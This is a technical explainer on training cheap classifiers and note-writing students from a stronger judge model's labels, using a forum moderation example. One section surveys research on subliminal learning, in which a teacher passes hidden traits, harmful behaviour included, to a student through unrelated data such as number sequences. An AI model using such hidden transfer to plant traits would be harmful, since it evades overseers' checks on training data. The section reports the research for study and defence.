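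Margin and entropy can rank posts differently. Suppose the student gives one post probabilities of 0.48 for harassment, 0.46 for allowed and 0.06 for spam, and gives another post 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26 for the same labels. The first has a margin of 0.04 and an entropy of 0.88, and the second has a margin of 0.61 and an entropy of 1.05. Margin sampling picks the first post because its top two labels are almost tied, while entropy picks the second because its probability is spread more evenly across all three labels. With retraining, entropy did worse than random selection on the science questions (69.3% against 70.3%), while margin did better than random on all four tasks.

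The committee consists of the current student and its four predecessors, and the rule measures the share of predecessors that disagree with the current student. It did nearly as well as margin, but it requires running five models on every case, which would raise the forum's cost per post from 11.9 to 15.9 units. Coreset compares each new case with those the judge has already labelled and calls the judge if none is similar enough. Commercial caches for language models work in much the same way. Ramírez and colleagues note that the method might do better on streams full of near-identical requests, unlike the ones they tested.

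Most of the benefit of a good rule came from the judge's answers to the selected cases. Across the five rules other than random, the final students' accuracy ranged only from 70.0% to 70.6% on average, while online accuracy ranged from 73.9% to 75.7%. Margin sampling sent the judge cases that the student would have got wrong, but it didn't produce a noticeably better student.

Careful selection can help the student more than this. *LLM on a Budget* (Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) combined uncertainty with chance, accepting or rejecting each case at random instead of applying a fixed cut-off. Students needed up to 80% fewer labels than with random sampling, the best result across several datasets and five kinds of student. The figure applies to training the student, not to the answers sent out along the way.

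Margin sampling also needs a reasonably accurate initial student, since a poor student's uncertainty is a weak guide to its errors. On the science questions, margin sampling scored slightly below front-loading when the first student had trained on 1,000 labels (72.6% against 73.1%) and above it after 3,000 (76.4% against 75.1%). Retraining every 100 requests instead of every 1,000 made almost no difference. For the forum, these results suggest sending every post to the judge for the first few thousand posts, then switching to margin sampling and retraining nightly. However, they come from streams with equally common labels and no change over time, while the forum has some labels that are more common than others and its posts change over time.

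### Learning when to defer

A fixed margin threshold relies on the student's confidence meaning the same thing from week to week, but the student keeps changing. In online cascade learning, Nie and colleagues train the deferral rule along with the students. Each action carries a penalty. The penalty for answering depends on how wrong the answer is, and the penalty for passing the case to the next model is μ times that model's price. Training aims to minimise the total penalty over the stream, so raising μ makes the system call the judge less. In the main experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the price was 1 for passing a case from logistic regression to BERT and 1,182 from BERT to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

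Each post first goes to the logistic regression, which computes a probability for each label. A small neural network, called a deferral network, uses these probabilities to estimate the chance that the logistic regression's answer differs from GPT-3.5 Turbo's. It can learn, for example, that 70% confidence in "spam" is more reliable than 70% confidence in "harassment". If the estimate is above one half, the post goes to BERT, which has its own deferral network. Whenever GPT-3.5 Turbo labels a post, the system adds the label to the store and updates both students and both deferral networks.

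The deferral networks learn only from posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo has labelled, which are mostly the ones the students were unsure about. The algorithm's random calls to GPT-3.5 Turbo add a few others, but only at the start. The team used a decay factor of 0.97 for the logistic regression on hate speech, so the chance of a random call falls to a twentieth of its starting value within about 100 posts.

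Nie and colleagues also prove a no-regret theorem, under which the system's average regret per case approaches zero as the stream grows. Regret is the system's total cost minus the cost of the best fixed policy, chosen with hindsight. They first analyze a simpler system that gives each model a fixed share of the cases. Its regret after T cases is at most proportional to √T, so the bound on the average halves when the stream is four times as long. They then argue that the cascade's deferral probabilities settle at their best values, which makes the cascade behave like the simpler system.

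This guarantee has three limits. It treats the judge's labels as true, so it doesn't count mistakes the cascade copies from the judge. It assumes a convex loss, which holds for logistic regression but not for BERT. It also compares the cascade with the best fixed policy, which may perform poorly when the stream changes.

The number of calls the cascade avoided depended heavily on the task. At accuracy close to that of GPT-3.5 Turbo, it avoided about 90% of calls on hate speech, 70% on IMDB film reviews, 30% on emotions and 20% on FEVER, a set of claims to check against general knowledge. The words in a film review usually reveal its verdict, but checking a claim about a politician's family requires facts that aren't in the claim. A logistic regression trained on GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels got only about 57% of FEVER claims right, where guessing would get about half. If a forum had a rule against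 false claims, the judge would probably have to keep reading most posts that make factual claims.

Nie and colleagues tested two changes in the stream of film reviews. When they sorted the reviews from shortest to longest, average accuracy with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge fell from 90.77% to 90.23%. When they held back all 8,140 reviews of comedies until the end, it rose slightly, to 90.85%. Both tests were mild, because the judge was good at every kind of review (95.5% on the shortest fifth and 92.4% on the longest) and the right label for a given review never changed. The average could also hide a temporary drop just after the comedies began. The results suggest that the loop can cope with new topics, but the tests didn't cover changes such as a new forum rule or a sudden wave of spam.

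### Setting the threshold

Whichever score the student produces, the forum needs a threshold below which a post goes to the judge. The simplest method is to set it from the budget. If the forum can afford 10,000 more calls and expects 100,000 more posts, it sends a post to the judge when the student's margin is among the lowest 10% seen so far. Ramírez and colleagues used this rule for the student that never retrained, and it did about as well as thresholds chosen using the whole stream.

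A budget rule doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy. Stogiannidis and colleagues instead chose thresholds that maximised discounted accuracy on labelled examples. Their student finds the five stored messages most similar to a new one and takes a weighted vote of their labels. It answers only if the five largely agree and the new message is close to them. The closeness requirement matters for unfamiliar messages, whose nearest neighbours may agree on a label but have little to do with the new message.

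On 3,080 messages from bank customers, with 77 possible intentions, the system called GPT-4 1,050 times and scored 82.68%, compared with 83.05% for GPT-4 alone. But the team used 1,001 human-labelled messages to set the thresholds, more than four times the 231 it used to start the student. Nie and colleagues also tuned their settings on a separate half of each dataset. Anyone starting a new loop would have to collect such data first.

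Some methods set the threshold with a statistical guarantee. *From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one that relies on a set of cases with known answers. For each possible threshold, the method counts how many of these cases the student would answer and how many of those answers would be wrong. It then computes the highest error rate that is plausible given these counts, and accepts the threshold only if that rate is tolerable.

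This takes many labels when the student's error rate is close to the limit. Suppose the forum wants to be 95% sure that the student errs on at most 5% of the posts it answers itself, and the observed rate is 4.5%. The forum would need about 4,700 labelled posts above the threshold. With 500, error rates above 6% would still be plausible. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) reports that an earlier method, SUPG, often missed its quality target because users set thresholds from small samples and its guarantee holds only approximately.

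A stricter guarantee can require more calls to the judge, though. In *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap*, Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared four cascades on ten collections of documents, with a yes-or-no question for each collection. The goal was 95% agreement with the judge, Qwen 3.6 27B. Two of the systems, LOTUS and BARGAIN, used the same small language model, so they had nearly the same opportunity to avoid calls to the judge. LOTUS, which relies on an approximate error estimate, avoided 83% of calls and met the target in 982 of 1,000 runs. BARGAIN, the method introduced in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, avoided 49% and met the target in 988. All 18 of LOTUS's failures were on legal documents and film scripts, which are long and hard to judge.

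Part of the difference comes from what BARGAIN tries to prove. If deferred cases count as correct, then

agreement with the judge = 1 − share kept × (1 − student's agreement on the cases it keeps)

If the student answers half the cases and disagrees with the judge on 10% of them, the system still reaches 95% agreement across all cases. BARGAIN requires 95% agreement on the student's cases alone. Hou and colleagues also had to adapt BARGAIN to their test by using the same cut-off for "yes" and "no" answers, which probably reduced its savings.

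The choice of threshold can matter more than the choice of student. In the same benchmark, a small network trained on the judge's labels avoided only 19% of calls to the judge on a collection of government reports. When Hou and colleagues kept this network but set its thresholds with LOTUS's method, it avoided 66% and met the target every time. Someone who saw only the first result might have tried to improve a student that was already good enough.

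Both the trained network and the untrained small language models tended to be overconfident, and the relation between confidence and accuracy varied from one collection to the next. A threshold that works for spam therefore can't be reused as is for harassment, and it won't stay right as the student changes. The cascade in *Compositional Online Learning for Semantic Data Processing Systems* (2026) re-estimates the relation between confidence and accuracy after each batch of data and adjusts its two thresholds to match. It takes the new labels from a random sample of the uncertain cases, so it costs little to run but provides little information about mistakes outside that range.

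### When the important label is rare

An accuracy target counts a missed violation and a wrongly flagged post as equally bad, so when violations are rare, a system can meet the target while missing most of them. About 8% of the forum's posts break the rules. A system that never flagged an acceptable post could miss about 60% of the violations and still reach 95% accuracy.

On the hate-speech data of Nie and colleagues, a system that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of about 89%, higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo's 83%. Among the trained systems, a logistic regression trained on 4,900 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels had the best accuracy at that budget, 85.0%, but its recall (sensitivity) was only 45.6%. The cascade with 507 calls had a lower accuracy of 82.7%, but its recall was 82.4%, close to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 83.3%.

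So the cascade kept the judge's ability to find hate speech while avoiding nine calls in ten, but it also flagged too many posts, as the judge did. If the test posts had the same share of hate speech as the full set, only about 37% of the posts the cascade flagged were hateful, compared with 39% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A forum that automatically removed flagged posts would therefore remove mostly posts that were not hateful.

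Hou and colleagues found the same weakness in accuracy targets when they varied how common "yes" answers were. They measured F1, which combines recall with the share of flagged cases that are correct. The four systems' F1 scores differed by more than 20 points when 10% of the cases were "yes", but by less than 3 points when 90% were. Accuracy for LOTUS and BARGAIN barely changed, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

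One remedy is to choose calls by their effect on F1 in the first place. *PROBE* (2026) trains a logistic regression on a language model's labels and uses its probabilities to estimate how many "yes" cases the system will find, miss or wrongly add. It then picks further cases for the language model according to how much they should improve

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

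Correctly rejected cases don't appear in this formula, so having many easy, harmless posts can't make the system look good. The estimate still counts the language model's answers as correct. A simpler option for the forum is to set a separate target for each kind of violation, such as missing at most 10% of the harassment the judge would catch, and to have the student defer to the judge more often until it meets those targets.

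### Results with newer models

The early experiments used judges from 2023, and both judges and cheap students have improved greatly since. *TRACER* (Rida, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and trained simple classifiers on its logged answers. A separate model uses the student's probabilities to estimate whether the student will agree with the judge. The system goes live only if agreement on unseen cases passes a chosen level; otherwise, the judge keeps answering every case.

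On the bank messages that Stogiannidis and colleagues used, with a required agreement of 95%, the student answered 83% of the test messages itself. The system was right on 81.6%, against 81.0% for the judge alone. On a set with 150 intentions, the student replaced the judge completely and scored 92.4%, against the judge's 93.1%. On a third task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, no student passed the check even with 10,000 correct labels. The classifiers used fixed numerical summaries of the text, which probably don't capture the logical relation between two sentences. As with FEVER, a student can sort requests by topic but fails when the answer requires reasoning or outside knowledge.

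The pre-launch check wasn't fully reliable. On the set with 150 intentions, agreement was 95.2% when the system went live but 93.0% on the test, below the 95% target. It's also unclear whether the learned deferral rule was worth having. A plain confidence threshold also met the target on the bank messages and let the student answer 88% of them, though that student had trained on all the data at once.

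Rida also reports that the student's share of the bank messages grew from 73% to 83% over five simulated days. But each day the store grew by the whole batch of about 2,000 messages, including those the student would have answered itself. In a real loop, a student that answered 73% of the messages would have added only about 530 new labels the next day, all from cases it found hard. The experiment therefore shows that more labels can raise the student's share, but it doesn't measure how fast a real loop would collect them.

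As small language models improve, the student may not need training at all. In Hou and colleagues' benchmark, a small network trained on the judge's labels avoided 51% of calls to the judge and met the agreement target in 850 of 1,000 runs. LOTUS did better on both measures using Qwen 3.5 9B without that training. The 51% is probably too high, because the judge had already labelled a fifth of the documents for training and calibration. That limits the possible saving to 80% of calls, but the reported saving is higher on three of the ten collections.

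The 9B model's input tokens cost 28% as much as the judge's, so running it on every document and passing 17% on to the judge saves only about 55%, before the cost of setting thresholds. The trained network costs almost nothing to run once the documents are in numerical form, but on seven of the ten collections, preparing them made the whole process slower than using the judge alone. For the forum, an untrained small model could be a sensible student in the first week, and a trained classifier would have to beat it on cost and accuracy to replace it.

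A middle option is to teach the cheap model through its prompt. In the system of Wu and colleagues, the strong model writes a short strategy each time it solves a deferred problem, and the weak model later receives the stored strategies for the most similar problems. This avoided up to 48% of the calls that an ordinary cascade made to the strong model. However, three of the four main test sets contained variations on the same mathematics problems, which is ideal for reusing strategies, and the weak model was GPT-3.5 Turbo. The method still suits a provider's model that the engineers can't retrain, and a forum where spammers keep rewording the same message.

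For a stable task, people may still be better teachers than a strong model. Stogiannidis and colleagues found that their simple nearest-neighbour student reached 92% on the bank messages when it had roughly 10,000 hand-labelled examples, compared with 82% for GPT-4. Three years later, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 81% on the same test messages, without the worked examples that GPT-4 had in its prompt. A student that copied either judge perfectly would have scored about ten points lower than the one trained on human labels.

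## Training a classifier on the judge's labels, and which errors it picks up

A student can be better or worse than the judge that labelled its training data, depending on whether the judge's mistakes are random. Random mistakes average out in training, but if the mistakes are concentrated in a kind of post that the student can recognise, it learns to repeat them.

### Random errors

Suppose the forum has only two labels, acceptable and violation, and the judge gives the wrong one with probability p, whatever the post says. Take a group of posts that look alike to the student, and let v be the share of them that break the rules. The share that the judge flags is

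flagged share = p + (1 − 2p) × v

As long as p is below one half, the flagged share is above one half exactly when v is. A student that gives each group its most common label therefore learns the same rule it would learn from perfect labels. If the judge errs at random on 10% of posts, a student that learned the rule perfectly would disagree with the judge on those posts and be right each time.

The cost of random errors is that the student needs more labels. Suppose 70% of the posts containing a certain phrase break the rules. The judge flags 66% of them if p = 0.1 and 58% if p = 0.3, so the majority is still on the right side but its lead over one half shrinks from 20 points to 16 or 8. The number of labels needed to tell a rate from one half grows with the inverse square of that lead, so random errors multiply it by roughly

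1 / (1 − 2p)²

This is about 1.6 for p = 0.1 and 6.25 for p = 0.3. The forum would need about 15,600 labels from the better judge, or 62,500 from the worse one, to learn as much as from 10,000 correct labels. At p = 0.5 the labels contain no information.

Real judges rarely make both kinds of mistake equally often. The forum's judge wrongly flags 5% of acceptable posts and misses 10% of violations. If these errors are random within each label, the judge flags more than half of a group when v is above 53%, rather than above 50%. This would have only a small effect on the student, changing its rule only for groups with v between 50% and 53%.

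### Errors that follow a pattern

Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 60% of the acceptable posts written in one dialect. The student can recognise the dialect but can't predict which of these posts the judge will reject. Rejecting them all matches the judge's labels 60% of the time, while accepting them all matches only 40% of the time. A student that minimises its error on the judge's labels will therefore reject them all.

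If the dialect accounts for 2,000 posts a day and 92% of them are acceptable, the judge would wrongly remove about 1,100 posts and the student about 1,840. More labels don't help, because they only give the student more evidence that rejection is the usual verdict. If the judge had wrongly rejected 40% of the acceptable posts instead, the same student would have accepted them all, treating the dialect more fairly than the judge did.

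If the judge's probability of rejection averages 0.6 on these posts, a student trained on soft labels learns to output about 0.6 for each. A student trained on many hard labels can reach a similar figure if its training rewards accurate probabilities, but soft labels provide this information with every post. Either way, the forum has to use the probability, because applying the more likely label would still remove every one of these posts. If the forum sends posts with confidence below 0.8 back to the judge, the judge will again wrongly reject 60% of these posts, so only a moderator or a better judge would fix the error.

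### Students trained on model labels and on human labels

The neural caching experiments of Ramírez and colleagues suggest that students tolerate a good deal of error. The judge was wrong on between 9% and 32% of cases, depending on the task, yet discarding every wrong label before training raised the final student's accuracy by only about 2 points. Wrong labels hurt margin sampling and front-loading about equally, although the researchers had expected margin sampling to suffer more because it sends the judge harder cases.

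On the fact-checking task, which has two labels, the students scored about 50% on test cases that the judge got wrong. A student that had copied all of the judge's mistakes would have scored zero, and guessing would have scored about 50%, so the students had neither absorbed the judge's mistakes nor learned to correct them. Discarding a wrong label also removes a hard example from training, so correcting the labels might have helped more than discarding them.

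*LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) compared training on a language model's labels with training on human labels. The task was to decide whether a tweet contained concrete information about a cyber threat. Llama-3.3-70B, which was right on about 90% of a human-labelled sample, labelled 11,451 tweets. Four small language models reached F1 scores of 0.924 to 0.933 when trained on these labels, and 0.935 to 0.954 when trained on 1,497 human labels.

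If Llama's errors had been random, about 2,300 of its labels should have trained a student as well as the 1,497 human ones did. The students had nearly five times that many and still did worse than with the human labels, so some of the errors were probably systematic. Extra labels helped a little. One student, CTI-BERT, scored 0.924 with as many Llama labels as there were human ones and 0.931 with the full set. Three of the four students scored lower when trained on both sources together than on the human labels alone, perhaps because Llama's labels outnumbered the human ones by almost eight to one.

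Model labels did better in an experiment on German TikTok comments. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared human labels with GPT-5.2's labels for training four small language models to detect hostility towards immigrants. With 3,800 labels from each source, the students trained on GPT-5.2's labels were about as good as those trained on human labels, and one was clearly better. With 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2, three of the four students beat their human-trained versions by 2.4 to 4.5 points of macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels), and the fourth was 2.2 points worse. The human labels cost $316, and the larger set of GPT-5.2 labels cost $28.

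The quality of the human labels may explain much of the difference between these two experiments. In the cybersecurity study, two people with expertise labelled each tweet, and the team kept only the tweets that both labelled the same way. In the TikTok study, each human training label came from a single crowdworker, and the crowdworkers often disagreed. A judge that makes few systematic errors can easily outperform a noisy annotator, especially when its labels are cheap enough to buy in bulk.

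Hakimi and colleagues also found errors like those in the dialect example. They grouped the comments into 22 topics and compared how often humans and models flagged comments in each topic. When GPT-5.2 answered a single question about hostility, it flagged comments on welfare and economic competition 28.7 percentage points more often than humans did. The gap fell to 0.7 points when the prompt asked separately whether the comment referred to immigrants and whether it portrayed them negatively.

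On border control, however, every combination of model and prompt tested flagged a share of comments that was 45 to 63 percentage points too high. The error hardly affected the overall scores, so nobody would have noticed it without checking each topic separately. The comparison covers only the judges' labels, so it doesn't show whether the student models exaggerated the error.

The students trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Among students trained on human labels, 2% to 14% of errors had a confidence above 90%, compared with 11% to 30% for students of GPT-5.2 and 21% to 39% for students of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. The student would never defer these cases, so the audit sample matters more.

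### Preparing the labels

The forum should store the judge's probabilities if the provider supplies them. They barely improved accuracy in the neural caching study, but the engineers can use them to find groups of posts the judge is unsure about. If the provider returns only a label, the engineers can estimate the probabilities from how often the judge rejects similar posts.

Balancing the classes can make systematic errors much worse. Because the judge flags only 12% of posts, the engineers may train on equal numbers of flagged and unflagged posts so that the student doesn't neglect violations. Each flagged post then counts about seven times as much as an unflagged one, and the student flags any recognisable group of posts that the judge flags more than 12% of the time. In the dialect example, even if the judge wrongly rejected only 15% of acceptable posts, the student would reject them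 all. The engineers can avoid this by converting the student's probabilities back to the real class shares before applying a threshold.

Another common step is to drop labels the judge was unsure about. This removes many random errors, but also borderline posts, which the student will still have to classify in use. In the dialect example, if the judge is unsure about posts in the dialect, the filter removes most of them and the student has to guess from posts in other dialects. If the judge is confidently wrong about them, the filter keeps its mistakes and may discard some of its correct labels.

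Keeping only labels on which several judges agree has a similar weakness, because models trained on similar data don't err independently. If three judges did err independently, each on 10% of posts, they would agree on 73% of posts and be wrong on only about one in 700 of those. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that Llama's labels on a subjective task had an average F1 of 0.44 against the majority of human annotators and 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, so the two models shared readings that the humans didn't.

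Even so, unanimous labels can be useful where experts are expensive. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) trained a model to find the relevant accounting regulation, using either 1,616 human-labelled pairs or 4,930 pairs on which three language models agreed. Training on human labels worked slightly better for regulations that appeared in training, and training on model labels worked better for new ones. The test included only 25 new regulations, so the largest difference, 48% against 32%, amounts to four regulations.

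The engineers can also look for the examples that would teach the student most. *Performance-Guided LLM Knowledge Distillation for Efficient Text Classification at Scale* (Di Palo, Singhi and Fadlallah, 2024) describes how a team at Amazon did this with hard negatives, which are cases the student gets wrong with high confidence. The team started with a BERT model and 1,000 human-labelled examples. In each round, Claude 3 Sonnet received the student's scores for every category and samples of its correct answers, mistakes and hard negatives. Claude then wrote 32 new labelled examples aimed at the student's weaknesses, and the student trained again. Training stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if the student stopped improving on a separate set of human-labelled cases.

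The benefit was largest when there were many categories. On Amazon reviews with 335 product categories, accuracy rose from 32.0% to 44.3%, above Claude's 41.6%. On news articles with four categories, it rose only from 88.4% to 89.5%, and the student was already better than Claude (82.6%) before it was trained on Claude's labels. The human labels clearly contributed to these results. Despite its higher overall accuracy, the student remained poor at rare product categories, with a macro-F1 of 0.159 against Claude's 0.364.

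Di Palo and colleagues initially identified hard negatives using mostly human labels. If the forum looked for posts on which the student confidently contradicts the judge, it would also collect the judge's mistakes. If moderators side with the student in 30% of disagreements, then 30% of the collected posts are mislabeled, compared with 5.4% of all posts the judge labeled. Training harder on the collected posts would teach the student errors it had avoided, so moderators should check them first.

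### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Besides errors that are visible in the labels, the student can in some conditions pick up traits of the teacher that are unrelated to the task. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the original design and repeats part of it.

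Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as owls, and then asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything other than numbers and trained a copy of the original model, without the instruction, on the rest. They trained a control student on numbers from a teacher that had no such instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the first student named owls much more often than the control did. They found that the effect also occurred with code and written reasoning, and that it could pass on harmful behaviour as well as animal preferences.

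They found the effect only when teacher and student started from the same base model. They explain that the instruction or training that gives the teacher its trait acts like a small shift away from the shared starting point. Training the student on any of the teacher's outputs moves its weights partly in the same direction, even if the outputs never mention the trait. This shift wouldn't be expected in a student that started from different weights.

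Later experiments confirmed the effect, but its strength varied between models. In van der Weijden and colleagues' tests, a Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) found that teachers also passed on preferences through solutions to maths problems and answers to ordinary instructions, which are closer to what a real loop would use.

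Researchers have debated whether the effect depends on the training method. Most of the experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when tested without a system prompt.

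In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) disagree that LoRA itself is the cause. They tuned the learning rate separately for each size of add-on and found that smaller add-ons transferred the preference more strongly. After training on the same 25,800 sequences, a student with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, while one with all its weights trained did so 3% of the time. Penalties that keep a student close to its original weights also strengthened the effect, as did more data. With far more data, students with all their weights trained acquired the preference too. This is a problem for a judge-as-teacher loop, because small add-ons and a growing store of examples make retraining cheap and effective.

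Sharing a base model now appears to make transfer much stronger, but not to be strictly required. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many small students on numbers from teachers with an animal preference and counted the students whose preference exceeded that of every control. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students exceeded every control, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction.

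Labels alone can also pass on a judge's preference. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), an unbiased student wrote number sequences, and a judge with a favourite animal determined only which sequence was better. Training the student on these choices increased its preference for that animal, and training on the reversed choices reduced it. However, the student and judge were copies of the same model, and the researchers based each choice on how much the judge's bias raised each sequence's probability. A judge that stated its verdict directly might pass on less of its preference. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge's scores can also pass on traits when used as a reward.

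The forum's classifier is unlikely to show this effect. It doesn't share a base model with the judge, and it can only output three labels, which can't express a trait like a preference for owls. The risk is greater for the student that writes notes to authors, particularly if the engineers use the same open-weight model as the teacher and as the student's starting point.

### A censored teacher whose students were not censored

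In July 2026 the AI company CTGT published *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026), which trained the American model GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek V4 Flash is a commercial Chinese model that avoids or softens answers on politically sensitive subjects, a trait that customers worry about.

The test for censorship used matched pairs of questions. One pair matched a question about the famine during China's Great Leap Forward with one about the 1930s famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four models from different American companies scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100, and the gap between the two answers' scores distinguished avoidance of Chinese subjects from general caution. On 76 pairs about politics, DeepSeek's average gap was 45 points. The gap for the student, GPT-OSS-120B, was 0.4 before training and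 −1.4 afterwards, so the test found no sign that it had learned DeepSeek's censorship.

CTGT sells models of this kind, so it has an interest in the result, but it released its questions and evaluation code. The result also fits the research on subliminal learning, since DeepSeek and GPT-OSS have different base models and any hidden transfer between them should be weak. The training data covered financial reasoning, so little in it would have triggered DeepSeek's censorship.

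Neither reason would help a forum that asked a censored model to label political posts. If the judge marked posts about the Tiananmen massacre as violations, a student with any base model would learn to do the same, because the labels themselves would be biased. Ordinary text can also carry a preference between unrelated models. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which this happened even after filtering, and follow-up work found that the text still contained subtle traces that readers and judges could often identify. The engineers should therefore choose a student from a different family, check the data for unwanted traits, and test the student on subjects outside its task.

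### Judges that favour their own students

Measuring a student by its agreement with the judge would hide many of these problems. In the dialect example, a student that wrongly rejects every acceptable post agrees with the judge more often than one that gets them all right. When students write text, the judge may also prefer the style they learned from it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase for the inflated scores that a judge gives students trained on its own or a related model's output.

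They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a student on each set of answers. Each judge then compared the students' answers in pairs. For a given student, the researchers took the win rate from its own teacher and calculated how far this was above the average of that rate and the rate from the rival judge:

leakage = (own teacher's win rate − average win rate) / average win rate

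The leakage score for a pair is the mean of this figure for the two students. If each teacher gave its own student 62% of the wins and the rival judge gave that student 38%, the score would be 24%. Li and colleagues found a similar score for GPT-4o and Gemini, 23.6% with Mistral-7B as the student and 27.9% with Qwen-2.5-14B. For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero with either student, so the bias isn't universal.

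The bias was weaker when the judge was only a relative of the teacher. These are the scores for Mistral-7B with teachers and judges from the GPT and Gemini families:

| Relation between teacher and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models from the same series | 8.9% |
| Different series in the same family | 2.8% |

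The training method also affected the score, which was 23.6% when the student copied the teacher's answers and 5.2% when it learned from the teacher's preferences between pairs of answers. The smallest students showed the most leakage, possibly because they pick up a teacher's formatting more easily than its reasoning. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it is biased is unlikely to help.

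Li and colleagues also compared GPT-4's choices with human ones, because a leakage score shows that two judges disagree in favour of their own students but not which judge is right. In each pair they used, one answer came from a student model trained on output from GPT-4 or a related model. They calculated how often GPT-4 chose the student's answer when humans preferred the other one, and subtracted how often it chose the other answer when humans preferred the student's. The difference was 17.8 percentage points. Warning the judge in its prompt didn't reduce the difference, but adjusting its scores with a separate calibration set cut it to 7.3 points.

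A judge from another model family would be a better check on the forum's note-writing student than the teacher that trained it. It would help less with the classifier, because models from different families can misread the same things, so the forum still has to rely on its gold set to check the classifier.

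## Training a student that writes text, with the teacher correcting the student's own outputs

The simplest way to train the forum's note-writing student is to have the teacher write several thousand notes and train the student to predict each next token. But the student then gets no practice continuing from its own mistakes. If it starts by citing the spam rule to someone who broke the harassment rule, it must finish a kind of note that never appeared in its training data.

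### How small errors add up

Suppose the student has a 1% chance of making an error at each step. If the errors are independent, a 200-step note has about a 13% chance (0.99^200) of containing none. The harm an error does depends on whether the student recovers. If it recovers by the next step, the average note contains 2 bad steps. If it never recovers, every step from the first error onwards is bad, and the average is 114.

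*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) shows that the worst case that motivated DAgger, in which errors grow with the square of the text's length, also applies to language models trained only on the teacher's text. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) measured the effect in a student that handles images and text, using 1,000 held-out examples with answers of more than 100 tokens. The differences between teacher and student accumulated faster along the student's own text than along the reference answers, and the gap widened with length.

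### The training step

In October 2025 the AI company behind Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* published a simple recipe for on-policy distillation, in which the teacher corrects the student's own text:

1. The student writes a note, and the software records the probability the student gave to each token it chose.
2. The teacher reads the post and the note, and computes the probability it would have given to each of those same tokens.
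3. The software gives each token a reward, which is the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's.
4. Training makes tokens with a positive reward more likely and tokens with a negative reward less likely. The updated student then writes new notes.

The teacher can process a whole note in one pass, whereas writing one would take a pass for every token. Each token gets its own reward, so the student doesn't have to finish the note.

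Thinking Machines Lab illustrates the rewards with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the answer is zero because the ice melts. The student treated the question as arithmetic and got it wrong. The largest penalties fell on the tokens that began the misleading phrases. Because the method scores each token only by how likely it is to follow the text before it, the wrong final answer, which was predictable by that point, received almost no penalty.

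### Forward and reverse KL

Averaged over the tokens the student might choose, the reward equals minus the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

reverse KL = sum over tokens of student's probability × log(student's probability / teacher's probability)

The reverse KL is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise. Suppose a note begins "Your post was" and only two next tokens are possible. The teacher gives "removed" a probability of 0.9 and "banned" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.6 and 0.4. If the student writes "removed", the reward is log(0.9/0.6), or +0.41. If it writes "banned", the reward is log(0.1/0.4), or −1.39. The student's average reward is 0.6 × 0.41 − 0.4 × 1.39 = −0.31, and the reverse KL is the negative of that, 0.31.

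Forward KL swaps the two models:

forward KL = sum over tokens of teacher's probability × log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

Here it is 0.23. Ordinary training on the teacher's texts minimises forward KL on average, even if the student sees only the words.

The direction of the KL divergence matters most when a small student can't match the teacher exactly. Suppose each opening of a note is a single token, and the teacher gives "Shame on you" a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest equally between "Your post" and "We removed". One student always writes "Your post", and another uses all three openings equally often. Reverse KL is lower for the first student (0.69, against 1.67 for the second). Forward KL is infinite for the first student, because it never writes "We removed", but only 0.40 for the second, even though that student writes "Shame on you" to a third of the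 authors. Reverse KL is the better fit for a forum that needs one acceptable note per author.

Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that the direction of the divergence and the source of the text are separate choices. A student can also learn from forward KL on its own text, if the teacher supplies probabilities for the tokens the student didn't choose.

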